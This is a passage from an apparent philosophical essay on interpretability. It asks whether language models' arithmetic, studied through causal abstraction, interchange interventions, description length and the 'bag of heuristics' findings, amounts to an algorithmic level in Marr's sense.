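Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. He required all inputs of one type to share an identical property that triggers the common mechanism, but a network's representation of "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar representations are enough if they lead to the same processing. She points to experiments in which researchers edited a fact stored in a model, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and the change carried over to differently worded prompts. The weaker condition may not be necessary for arithmetic, because Haiku has features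 for numbers that end in 6, and these are close to the identical property that Davies required.

Evidence from learning is rarer because few developers publish copies of a model saved throughout training. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 is the clearest case, because it eventually gave correct answers for nearly all the pairs left out of its training data, just as Evans's combining speaker understands sentences the speaker was never taught.

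### Matching an algorithm step by step

A shared mechanism might still not implement a proposed algorithm. Causal abstraction tests whether it does by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and the corresponding part of the network, then comparing the effects.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A two-step algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Given two circles followed by a square and a star, it labels the first pair "same" and the second "different", so it answers "no".

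In an interchange test, the researcher replaces the algorithm's result for the first pair with the result from another input, such as "different" for a moon and a triangle. The algorithm now has "different" for both pairs, so it should answer "yes". The researcher then runs the network on the original input, but copies in the activations from the other input that are supposed to hold the first result. If the network also switches to "yes", and its answers match the algorithm's across many combinations of inputs, then it has something that plays the role of that intermediate result.

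The general condition is

τ(Run(network after change i)) = Run(algorithm after change ω(i))

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω pairs each change to the network with a change to the algorithm. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as making the paired change to the algorithm and running it. In practice, researchers report the percentage of tested swaps for which the two outcomes agree.

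Geiger and colleagues show a small hand-built network in which the translation is simple. The numbers x₁ and x₂ represent the first pair. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when the numbers match, so these two neurons hold the first result. A trained network spreads such results over many neurons. In earlier work on a network trained on this task, researchers found no set of neurons that matched the intermediate results, but they found a match after rotating the space of activations, which describes the same vectors with new axes.

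The case for calling this a computational explanation assumes that an explanation should identify what makes a difference to the outcome and show what would happen if something changed. An algorithm that passes the interchange test does both, and researchers can use it as a guide to controlling the network. Geiger and colleagues also give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and the part must be capable of misrepresenting the thing.

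The sum that Llama 3.1 8B computes in layer 18 seems to meet all three conditions. Researchers found the sum there, later layers used it in problems about both months and hours, and replacing it with the sum from another problem could make the model give the wrong month.

### When the translation does the work

The weak point of the test is the translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They assumed that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are; that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every output; and that the network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.

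The result holds because a complicated translation can do the algorithm's computation itself. If a layer's vector still identifies the whole input, the translation can calculate the algorithm's intermediate value from that vector. After a swap, it can supply whichever vector makes the network give the required answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They asked Pythia models to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, which can't do the task. When the researchers allowed only rotations, the match was close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

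One reply is to test whether the match holds on new kinds of input. When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible translation failed, as one would expect if it had memorised its training cases. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it. In the task with pairs of objects, the researchers tried an algorithm that starts by copying the first object. Even their flexible translations matched it only about half the time, though they suspect a larger translation would have done better.

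Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that implementing an algorithm is not enough for a good explanation. They describe a circuit that computes the final answer from all four objects in one step and also records, in a variable that nothing else uses, whether the first pair matches. With a sufficiently complicated translation, this circuit also implements the two-step algorithm. But the algorithm would be a poor guide to the circuit's behaviour in new cases, because the circuit never compares the results for the two pairs. They argue that a useful explanation has to rely on parts that the system uses and that handle new inputs in the same way.

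This reply is persuasive, but it makes success on new inputs part of the evidence for an algorithm, and the interchange score alone doesn't show whether the model succeeds on them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also cautions that even exact agreement under intervention does not establish which part of the network holds each of the algorithm's variables.

### A carry that the model doesn't need

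Limiting the translation to simple geometry doesn't fully solve the problem, as a study of addition shows most clearly. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. If the model has one, copying its value ("no carry") from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Rotations alone could not produce this effect reliably. A slightly more flexible translation, which also stretched and slanted two of the rotated axes, succeeded in several layers, so the model had a carry according to the interchange score.

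The researchers then examined the plane that the translation had found in layer 20. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Pushing along a second, perpendicular direction raised or lowered the model's answer by ten. The translation had linked the two, so that a difference along one direction produced a push along the other, but the researchers found no evidence that the model itself connects them. Removing the whole plane reduced accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1. The researchers could also use the carry direction to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a carry would not do.

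They call such a combination a parasite feature. The small drop is strong evidence that the model doesn't depend on this plane, though other components might have compensated for its loss. The detailed analysis covers only one plane in one layer, so Llama might still have a carry elsewhere.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter assumptions. This matters for the 28-neuron mechanism because the sum was located with a method of this kind. Unlike the carry, however, the mechanism has further support, since removing the 28 neurons destroyed most of the model's ability to add. A high interchange score is best treated as a reason to run such a removal test rather than as a substitute for it.

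### How long the description is

None of these tests directly measures whether a mechanism is compact. The principle of minimum description length, from information theory, does so by counting the bits needed to write down a set of rules and to correct every case the rules get wrong:

total length = length of the rules + length of the corrections

A set of rules is compact if this total is much smaller than a full table of answers for the same problems. The table below gives rough counts for addition, excluding the short instructions for using each description.

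| Description | Numbers from 0 to 99 (bits) | Numbers from 0 to 300 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Full table of answers | 80,000 | 906,000 |
| Digit table and table of estimates | 2,800 | 26,400 |
| Positions on five circles | 5,100 | 11,500 |
| 3,200 neuron rules | Not known | 96,000 |
| Column addition | 500 | 500 |

The full table for the smaller range has 10,000 entries of 8 bits each, enough to pick one of 199 possible answers. The next row follows Haiku's method of combining an estimate with a last digit. It has 100 digit entries of 4 bits each, and 400 estimates of 6 bits each if each number falls into one of 20 bands. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000, with two 8-bit coordinates for each position. The circle with period 1,000 is included to distinguish 14 from 114, which a real model may do in another way. Column addition needs 100 sums of single digits at 5 bits each,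 however long the numbers are.

The count assumes that each neuron rule takes 30 bits to state what the neuron responds to, what it favours and how strongly. Llama 3's thousands of rules cover about 90,000 additions, or 28 per rule, so there are far fewer rules than memorising each addition separately would take. If these rules reproduced the model's answers, stating them would take about one-ninth as many bits as the table of answers.

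Nobody has shown that they do, so corrections could add many bits. Each correction would take about 27 bits, 17 to identify the sum and 10 to give the answer. The rules and their corrections are therefore shorter than the table if the rules get at least two-thirds of the sums right. So a bag of heuristics can be much more compact than a table but much less compact than column addition.

These verdicts depend heavily on the language of the description. If the language includes cosines, five periods and a formula describe the circles in perhaps a hundred bits. If it includes addition, "a + b" describes every accurate adder in a few bits, even one that is a lookup table. Describing the answers alone can't distinguish between mechanisms, so the description also has to predict what happens inside the network.

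Counting raw weights gives the opposite result. Each of the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B has three vectors of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the 28 neurons take up about 5.5 million bits, nearly 70 times as many as the full table for numbers below 100. They look compact only when described by their periods. In theory, changing the description language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But for a task as small as two-digit addition, that amount can exceed the length of the whole description.

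How much error we allow matters just as much. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the sums of numbers from 0 to 99 right, so "add the numbers" is a very short description of the model if we let the description be wrong a fifth of the time. To predict every answer, we would have to add about 1,950 corrections of 22 bits each, or 43,000 bits, which is more than half the length of the full table. Describing the pattern in the mistakes can save some of those bits, since most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by ten. An account that predicts those mistakes describes the model better than perfect addition does, even though its rules are longer.

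Geiger and colleagues argue that an algorithm's length matters because people and neural networks both tend to learn in ways that favour short descriptions, so a short algorithm that fits the known cases is more likely to predict new ones. This is a reason to try the short account first, but it can't replace evidence from inside the network.

### Which findings pass which tests

All the mechanisms below meet the textbook definition, so the table leaves it out.

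| Finding | One mechanism for many cases | Interchange test | Shorter than a full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B | Passes for each rule's own cases, with partial loss | Not tested as a vote | Yes, if the labels reproduce most answers |
| Digit table and estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Passes for pairs of last digits | Passes in a few detailed cases | Yes |
| 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Passes across sums, months, weekdays and hours | Passes often, but not always | Yes, if described by periods |
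| Proposed carry in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B | Fails, because removal has little effect | Passes only with the more flexible translation | Not applicable |
| Small network for addition modulo 113 | Passes, including on pairs it never trained on | Passes a similar test, with a formula in place of neurons | Yes |

The gap in the first row is the easiest to fill, because causal abstraction doesn't require an algorithm to be neat. The high-level model can be the vote, with one variable for each group of rules. A researcher could take the activity of all the range neurons on a problem with an answer between 180 and 210, and copy it into the model's run on 226 − 68. The other rules would still favour numbers that end in 8 and leave remainder 2 on division by 3. The only such number in the new range is 188, so the model should give that answer. If predictions like this held across thousands of problems,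 the bag of heuristics would pass the same test as the neater mechanisms, at least for the stage that chooses the answer.

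## Whether the findings remove the algorithmic level

The findings about arithmetic suggest an argument that language models have no algorithmic level:

- A network has an algorithmic level only if some description above the tensor operations is both compact and causally accurate.
- Studies of arithmetic in language models have found only many overlapping rules.
- Many overlapping rules do not make a compact description.
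- So these models have no algorithmic level, at least for arithmetic.

Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use one general procedure, but they don't conclude that the findings remove the algorithmic level. They present the heuristic rules as a real mechanism.

The argument requires a description to be both compact and accurate because either is easy to achieve alone. The formula "a + b" is compact but predicts nothing about what happens inside the network, while the full list of tensor operations predicts everything but takes billions of numbers to write down. The textbook definition of an algorithm doesn't require compactness, so it would count the tensor operations as the algorithm and can't settle the question.

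### Processes with no simpler description

Marr, whose levels the argument is based on, accepted that some problems have no neat theory. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls a theory Type 1 if it explains what a system computes and why, separately from any method of computing it. For example, mathematicians can define the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, without choosing a way to calculate it. A problem has only a Type 2 theory when many processes acting at once solve it, and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

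Marr's main candidate was protein folding. At each moment only a few of the forces on the molecule matter, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, so it fails if most of them matter at some stage.

In Llama 3, many rules usually support each answer, but each rule may be decisive for a few problems, such as those where only the remainder on division by 3 separates two candidate answers. An account that left out the minor rules would mispredict the model's answers to those problems. If most rules are decisive for some problems, no accurate account can be much shorter than the full list of rules.

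Marr also warned that a neat theory can predict well and still be wrong about the mechanism. The vision scientist Bela Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if certain simple statistics of their brightness differ. This fitted much of the data, but Julesz then found textures that people couldn't tell apart even though these statistics differed. Marr preferred an untidy set of processes that group parts of an image. Someone who doubts that language models add with circles could say that the circle account is another theory like Julesz's.

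However, a Type 2 problem still has an algorithm, even though it lacks a separate theory of what the system computes. In the same article, Marr describes an algorithm as the part of a solution that specifies how the computation is done, and a set of interacting processes specifies that. Addition is also an odd candidate for Type 2, because mathematicians already have a complete theory of it.

A defender of the argument could answer that the model isn't really adding. Marr suspected that people calculating in their heads are likewise "doing something well, but it is not arithmetic." A language model may be good at predicting text that happens to contain sums. But how it makes those predictions is still a question about its algorithm.

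Marr points out that failing to find a Type 1 theory doesn't show that none exists, because a large and clumsy set of processes can hide a simple theory. He also says that a Type 2 theory's only virtue may be that it works, so it is interesting only if it does. The published rules for Llama 3 don't yet meet this standard, because nobody has calculated the model's answers from the rules alone.

### Explaining how the network learned instead

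If no compact description of the trained network exists, researchers could try to understand its training instead. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) recommend seeking understanding in the network's objective, architecture and learning rule. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. People understand the code well, but hardly anyone would claim to understand how the weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

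One reason to expect that a network's weights have no short summary is that some knowledge can't be reduced to a few rules. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Go seems to need a very large number of rules, and any short list leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Much of what people know is like Go in this way. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no principle generates these facts. A network that has learned such facts has to store them, so its description can't be much shorter than the facts themselves.

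Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strong for language models as a whole but weaker for addition. The facts of addition follow from a few principles, and Lillicrap and Kording expect researchers to be good at building models where the world is simple. For example, a short formula can replace most of the neurons in a small network that adds modulo 113.

Their requirement of compactness also concerns what people can understand. They allow that other intelligent beings might reason about systems with no compact description. A description with 3,200 rules may be too long for a person to grasp as a whole but still be accurate and much shorter than the weights. An algorithmic level could therefore exist even if people don't find it satisfying.

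Knowing how a network was trained also cannot replace a description of what it learned. Networks trained with the same code can learn to use different frequencies for modular addition if they start from different random weights. To predict the effect of removing one frequency from a particular network, a researcher has to know which frequencies that network uses.

Lillicrap and Kording leave room for an "intermediate language" between the code and the weights. Their test is whether people could use the language to write a powerful network directly, without training one. Researchers are close to this for modular addition, because the formula specifies what the neurons should do, but nobody could yet write the arithmetic neurons of Llama 3 from the list of heuristics.

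### Rules as approximations

Some psychologists pose a different challenge by explaining thought as the combined effect of many simple processes. In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) compare the mind to an anthill. An anthill can have an elaborate network of passages even though no ant has a plan of it. When gas builds up, ants move grains of dirt outside, which lets the gas escape and also shapes the nest.

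On this view, familiar units of description are often only approximate. People usually divide words into syllables, for example, but "memory" has more than two syllables and fewer than three. The past tense is another example. In one theory, people form "baked" with a rule and store exceptions such as "took" separately. McClelland and colleagues prefer models in which a single network handles both regular and irregular verbs, which differ in degree.

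The heuristics in Llama could be approximations of this kind, since many of the labels fit their neurons only loosely. McClelland and colleagues also describe how supporters of a high-level theory can protect it from refutation by counting the facts that fit as evidence and blaming those that don't on implementation details nobody has worked out. Someone who believes in range rules could do the same by calling every unexpected neuron response "noise".

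But these psychologists don't reject the algorithmic level. They say they give equal weight to function, algorithm and implementation, and they object to high-level theories that ignore the mechanism. One of their own examples concerns a mistake that infants make. Infants aged 8 to 10 months who have repeatedly found a toy in one place will often reach there again, even after watching someone hide it in a second place. The older explanation was that they don't understand that objects continue to exist. The alternative is a model in which units for different directions of reach add up what the infant has just seen and the memory of earlier reaches. It correctly predicted that changing the infant's posture would remove the error. This model is a theory at the algorithmic level because it describes representations and how they change, without simulating individual brain cells.

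In discussing Marr, Ku and colleagues remark that neural networks blur the algorithmic and implementation levels. They conclude that explanations of networks may combine parts from both levels, which is a weaker claim than saying that one level is missing. They also mention proposals to split Marr's algorithmic level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it. Marr had used a similar division himself in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), which lists four levels, including one between algorithm and hardware at which an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms". The neurons for a range rule might belong at that level.

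Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use rules and symbols to describe the problem that a network solves, which is Marr's computational level, and place the network's own representations and processes at the algorithmic level. Two of the five researchers, Griffiths and McCoy, also worked on the paper by Ku and colleagues, which instead puts neurons and circuits at the level of implementation. So whether a finding about a neuron counts as algorithmic depends on the scheme. The useful question is whether any description shorter than the tensor operations predicts what the network does.

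### What the rules can predict

The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found refer to ranges, remainders and digits, none of which appear in a list of tensor operations. The rules also help predict the effects of interventions. If a group of neurons responds to answers from 150 to 180, removing it should impair performance more on 226 − 68 (158) than on 226 − 18 (208). Someone who had only the weights would need to run the damaged network on each problem to find this out.

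A set of many overlapping rules is therefore an at least partly accurate description of the model above the level of tensor operations. This considerably weakens the argument that there is no algorithmic level, because the rules cited as evidence could themselves be that level. The argument can hold only if the rules are too inaccurate or too numerous to qualify.

There is a fairly good case that the rules are too inaccurate to serve as an algorithmic-level description. Some of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B matched no rule, and many of the others failed to respond to problems that their rule covers. So far, researchers can use the rules to predict averages over groups of problems, but not which of the covered problems the model will still get right after they remove all the neurons for a rule.

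Unreliable neurons can form a reliable rule if there are enough of them. Suppose that each neuron for a rule responds to 60 per cent of the problems the rule covers, and that the neurons miss problems independently. With ten neurons, fewer than half respond on about 17 per cent of the problems. With 100 neurons, that falls to about 2 per cent. The rule would then describe the group accurately, even though it describes each neuron poorly. But if all the neurons miss the same problems, adding neurons doesn't help, and the rule describes the group wrongly on those problems. A researcher could tell which case holds by measuring whether the neurons miss the same problems.

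The neurons that match no rule need a different test, because they could be doing something important that nobody has looked for. Researchers could replace every labelled neuron in Llama 3 with its rule, much as Singh and colleagues replaced neurons in OthelloGPT with decision trees, and hold the unlabelled ones at their average activations. The unlabelled neurons would matter little if the model still got most of its arithmetic right, but a collapse in accuracy would mean that the list of rules is missing something essential.

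### Which operations count as one step

How many rules are too many depends partly on the machine that runs them. Computer scientists have long described machines at several levels. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) defines a level by the medium the system processes, the components that do the basic processing, the laws for combining those components, and the laws that determine how the whole system behaves. The table applies this definition to a transformer.

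| | Tensor operations | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Arrays of numbers | Properties such as "the first number ends in 6" |
| Components | Matrix multiplications and non-linear functions | Rules that detect a pattern and change scores or features |
| Combination | Each layer adds to the residual stream | Later rules can use what earlier rules wrote |
| Behaviour | The final vector determines the logits | The answer with the highest total wins |

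Newell adds that we can define each level without mentioning the others, and can also reduce it to the level below. Programmers, for example, rarely need to know about logic circuits. The heuristics fit this description less well. Engineers design computers so that circuit details don't affect the program, but training doesn't separate a network's levels in this way. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and the strength of a heuristic depends on the exact weights. McClelland (2010) similarly views symbol systems like Newell's as "sometimes useful approximate characterizations" of human thought that don't fully capture its flexibility and sensitivity to context.

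The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in the 1980s that an algorithm makes sense only relative to a fixed stock of primitive operations, each of which the system performs in a single step. A chip with a circuit for multiplication can work out 7 × 23 in one step, while a chip that can only add needs a loop. For Pylyshyn, two systems use the same algorithm in the full sense only if they go through the same steps with the same primitives.

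A transformer's basic operations are copying by attention heads and pattern matching by MLP neurons. It can match thousands of patterns at once in every layer, but it has only a few dozen layers. A procedure that suits a transformer would therefore do many things in parallel and few in sequence. A bag of heuristics has this form, and so do the parallel adders in computer chips. Column addition goes one digit at a time, which suits a person working by hand.

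Marr counted parallel procedures as algorithms too. His 1977 article gives the example of the Fourier transform, which a digital computer can calculate in a series of steps and an optical device can calculate all at once. He says the choice of algorithm usually depends on the hardware.

This defence works only if the choice of primitives has limits. If "add two numbers" were a primitive, Llama 3 would have a one-step algorithm for addition and there would be nothing to explain. Pylyshyn treated the choice as an empirical question. One of his tests was whether a person's beliefs and goals could change how an operation works, because they shouldn't be able to change a primitive. That test is hard to apply to a network, but Newell's requirement of reduction is easier. Matching a pattern and writing a vector reduces directly to the weights of one neuron, while adding two numbers reduces to hundreds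 or thousands of neurons. An explanation of addition has to describe how those neurons produce the sum.

The choice of primitives also doesn't explain how many heuristics a model uses. A model that can match thousands of patterns at once could use that ability to implement a needlessly large lookup table or a small set of circular representations. If heuristics suit a transformer, they are a reasonable kind of algorithm for it, but any particular set of them could still be larger than necessary.

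### Children who use several methods

Psychologists already accept theories of arithmetic in which one person uses several methods. In the 1980s, Robert Siegler studied how young children solve problems such as 3 + 5. A child might remember the answer, count on from 5, count out both numbers starting from one, or turn the problem into an easier one. The same child might use different methods on different days.

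Siegler and Jeff Shrager explained the choice with a model of memory. Each problem is linked to several possible answers, some more strongly than others. The child first tries to recall an answer and states it if the link is strong enough. Otherwise the child may try again before counting. Each time the child reaches an answer by counting, the link between the problem and that answer gets stronger, so recall gradually replaces counting. Psychologists treat this as a theory of the process, which places it at Marr's algorithmic level, even though it contains no single procedure for addition.

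The comparison is limited because a child usually settles on one method for each problem, while a network adds the contributions of many rules at once. Counting on from the larger number also works for any two whole numbers, given enough time, but a range rule covers only part of the problem. A critic could say that counting makes Siegler's theory algorithmic and that the bag of heuristics has no equivalent. Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to the children in this respect, because each entry in its digit table serves a large class of sums.

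Siegler also found that averaging can make several procedures look like one, a problem that could affect research on language models. Earlier psychologists had noticed that children's average time on an addition problem rose with the smaller of the two numbers, as though they always counted on from the larger one. When Siegler asked the children how they had solved each problem, they reported using this method on only about a third of the problems.

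A mathematical form fitted to all of a model's sums could hide a mixture of methods. Conversely, if a model used two neat procedures for different problems, pooling the neurons from both would make them look like a disorderly collection. To guard against both mistakes, researchers could first group the problems by which neurons matter for each, then look for a mechanism within each group.

### Heuristics as "all there is"

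The most general claim about heuristics comes from a LessWrong post, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (Sodium, 2024), which proposes treating them as the basic unit for understanding every neural network. The post defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. In this account, each layer contains several heuristics, later layers use their outputs, and the network handles new cases by combining familiar heuristics in new ways. The post also claims, less confidently, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond.

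Despite its title, Sodium's post doesn't support the argument against an algorithmic level. Sodium uses "all there is" to mean that heuristics are a useful model of what networks compute, and accepts that they could carry out search or planning. The post's least ambitious goal is to break a single forward pass into between a thousand and a million heuristics that reproduce its output. A more ambitious goal is to find all the heuristics for a task, which Sodium equates with a causal abstraction of that task. Both goals assume that networks can be described at a level above tensor operations.

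*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* acknowledges the hypothesis's main weakness. Almost any computation can be broken down into simple functions if the bag is large enough, so the hypothesis is compatible with any behaviour. Sodium replies that the hypothesis includes one claim that could be false, namely that people will be able to understand the resulting description.

A reader objected that this claim doesn't follow from the rest. Logic gates are easy to understand one at a time, but a computer made of them is almost impossible to understand at that level. Sodium answered that people probably wouldn't need to consider so many heuristics at once. This is plausible for 36 + 59 in Haiku, where a short graph shows most of the structure, but less so for the 3,200 neurons that support each operation in Llama 3.

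Another commenter suggested making the hypothesis testable by limiting how heuristics may connect. For example, each one might depend on fewer than five heuristics below it and pass on at most 30 bits. Sodium preferred to wait for more experiments before adding such limits, but a study could contradict a hypothesis with definite limits. The number five was only an illustration, but Haiku's feature for sums ending in 5 would just break that limit, because five pairs of digits produce that ending (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8).

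A third objection was that models also have procedures that generalise. The evidence was GPT-4's performance on simple ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. It did well at undoing a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in online text, but it also did better on small shifts than on large ones. A process that moves letters one step at a time and sometimes makes a mistake explains the second pattern more easily than frequency does. Sodium replied that heuristics for moving one letter forward, combined a limited number of times, would produce the same pattern, and accepted that such a set might count as an algorithm, which left the two sides disagreeing mostly about words.

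The post also notes that simple heuristics are easier for researchers to find than complicated structures, so the literature will be biased toward them whatever networks are really like. This bias affects the claim that studies have found "only" overlapping rules, because testing one neuron at a time will miss a procedure that exists only across many neurons.

### A procedure spread over many neurons

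Some researchers think that a compact algorithm does exist, and that the rules are what it looks like when its neurons are examined separately. The best example in a language model is the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that compute a sum on several circles, and the best in small networks is the general plan that McCracken and colleagues propose. If either account is right, the claim that studies have found only overlapping rules is false.

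Temperature and pressure are enough for many predictions about a gas, even though nobody can list the position of every atom in it. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a similar summary works for brains, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique. Their objection is reasonable in general but doesn't fit the networks trained on modular addition, where the differences between neurons with the same frequency cancel. A few frequencies can therefore summarise hundreds of neurons, much as temperature summarises atoms.

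Llama's arithmetic neurons are less uniform, and because there are only 28 of them, in six groups, their individual differences are less likely to cancel out. A sceptic can also reasonably object that the neat mechanism describes only one stage of the computation, and that it drew attention because it is neat.

The removal test only partly answers the sceptic's objection. It shows that the 28 neurons, unlike the carry, are necessary for Llama to add, but not that they use circles to compute the sum. Llama would also fail without them if they computed it another way.

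### Different mechanisms for different tasks

These positions may conflict less than they seem to, because they may describe different computations. In a footnote to his 1977 article, Marr says his two types of theory are the ends of a spectrum. He also gives his account of how people recognise solid objects as an example that combines both types. The account uses a simple representation, similar to a stick figure, but getting that representation from an image requires several further steps, and he expected some of them to have no neat theory.

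A language model's arithmetic could be mixed in the same way. Llama might add two small numbers by representing them as points on circles, use looser rules to turn the result into a token, and multiply with something closer to a lookup table. In the citation example, Haiku already combines a reusable digit table with facts about when a journal began. No short rule would produce those facts, so that part of the mechanism can't be compact.

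The mixed view could fit any result, so to be useful it has to predict which tasks will have compact mechanisms. Lillicrap and Kording's reasoning suggests that the task itself must have a short description. This condition explains the difference between sums and the founding dates of journals, but not between addition and multiplication, since "a × b" is as short as "a + b". Pylyshyn's idea adds a second condition, that the short description must suit the machine's primitive operations. A transformer can add by rotating a circle, but has no equally simple way to multiply on one.

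Together, the two conditions predict that a single model will use a shared mechanism for addition and subtraction over a wide range of numbers, and a larger set of more specialised rules for multiplication. A study could check this by counting the neurons each operation needs as the range of numbers grows. The count should rise slowly for addition and much faster for multiplication. If addition needed a new set of neurons for every hundred numbers, the mixed view would be wrong about the task where a compact mechanism seems most likely.
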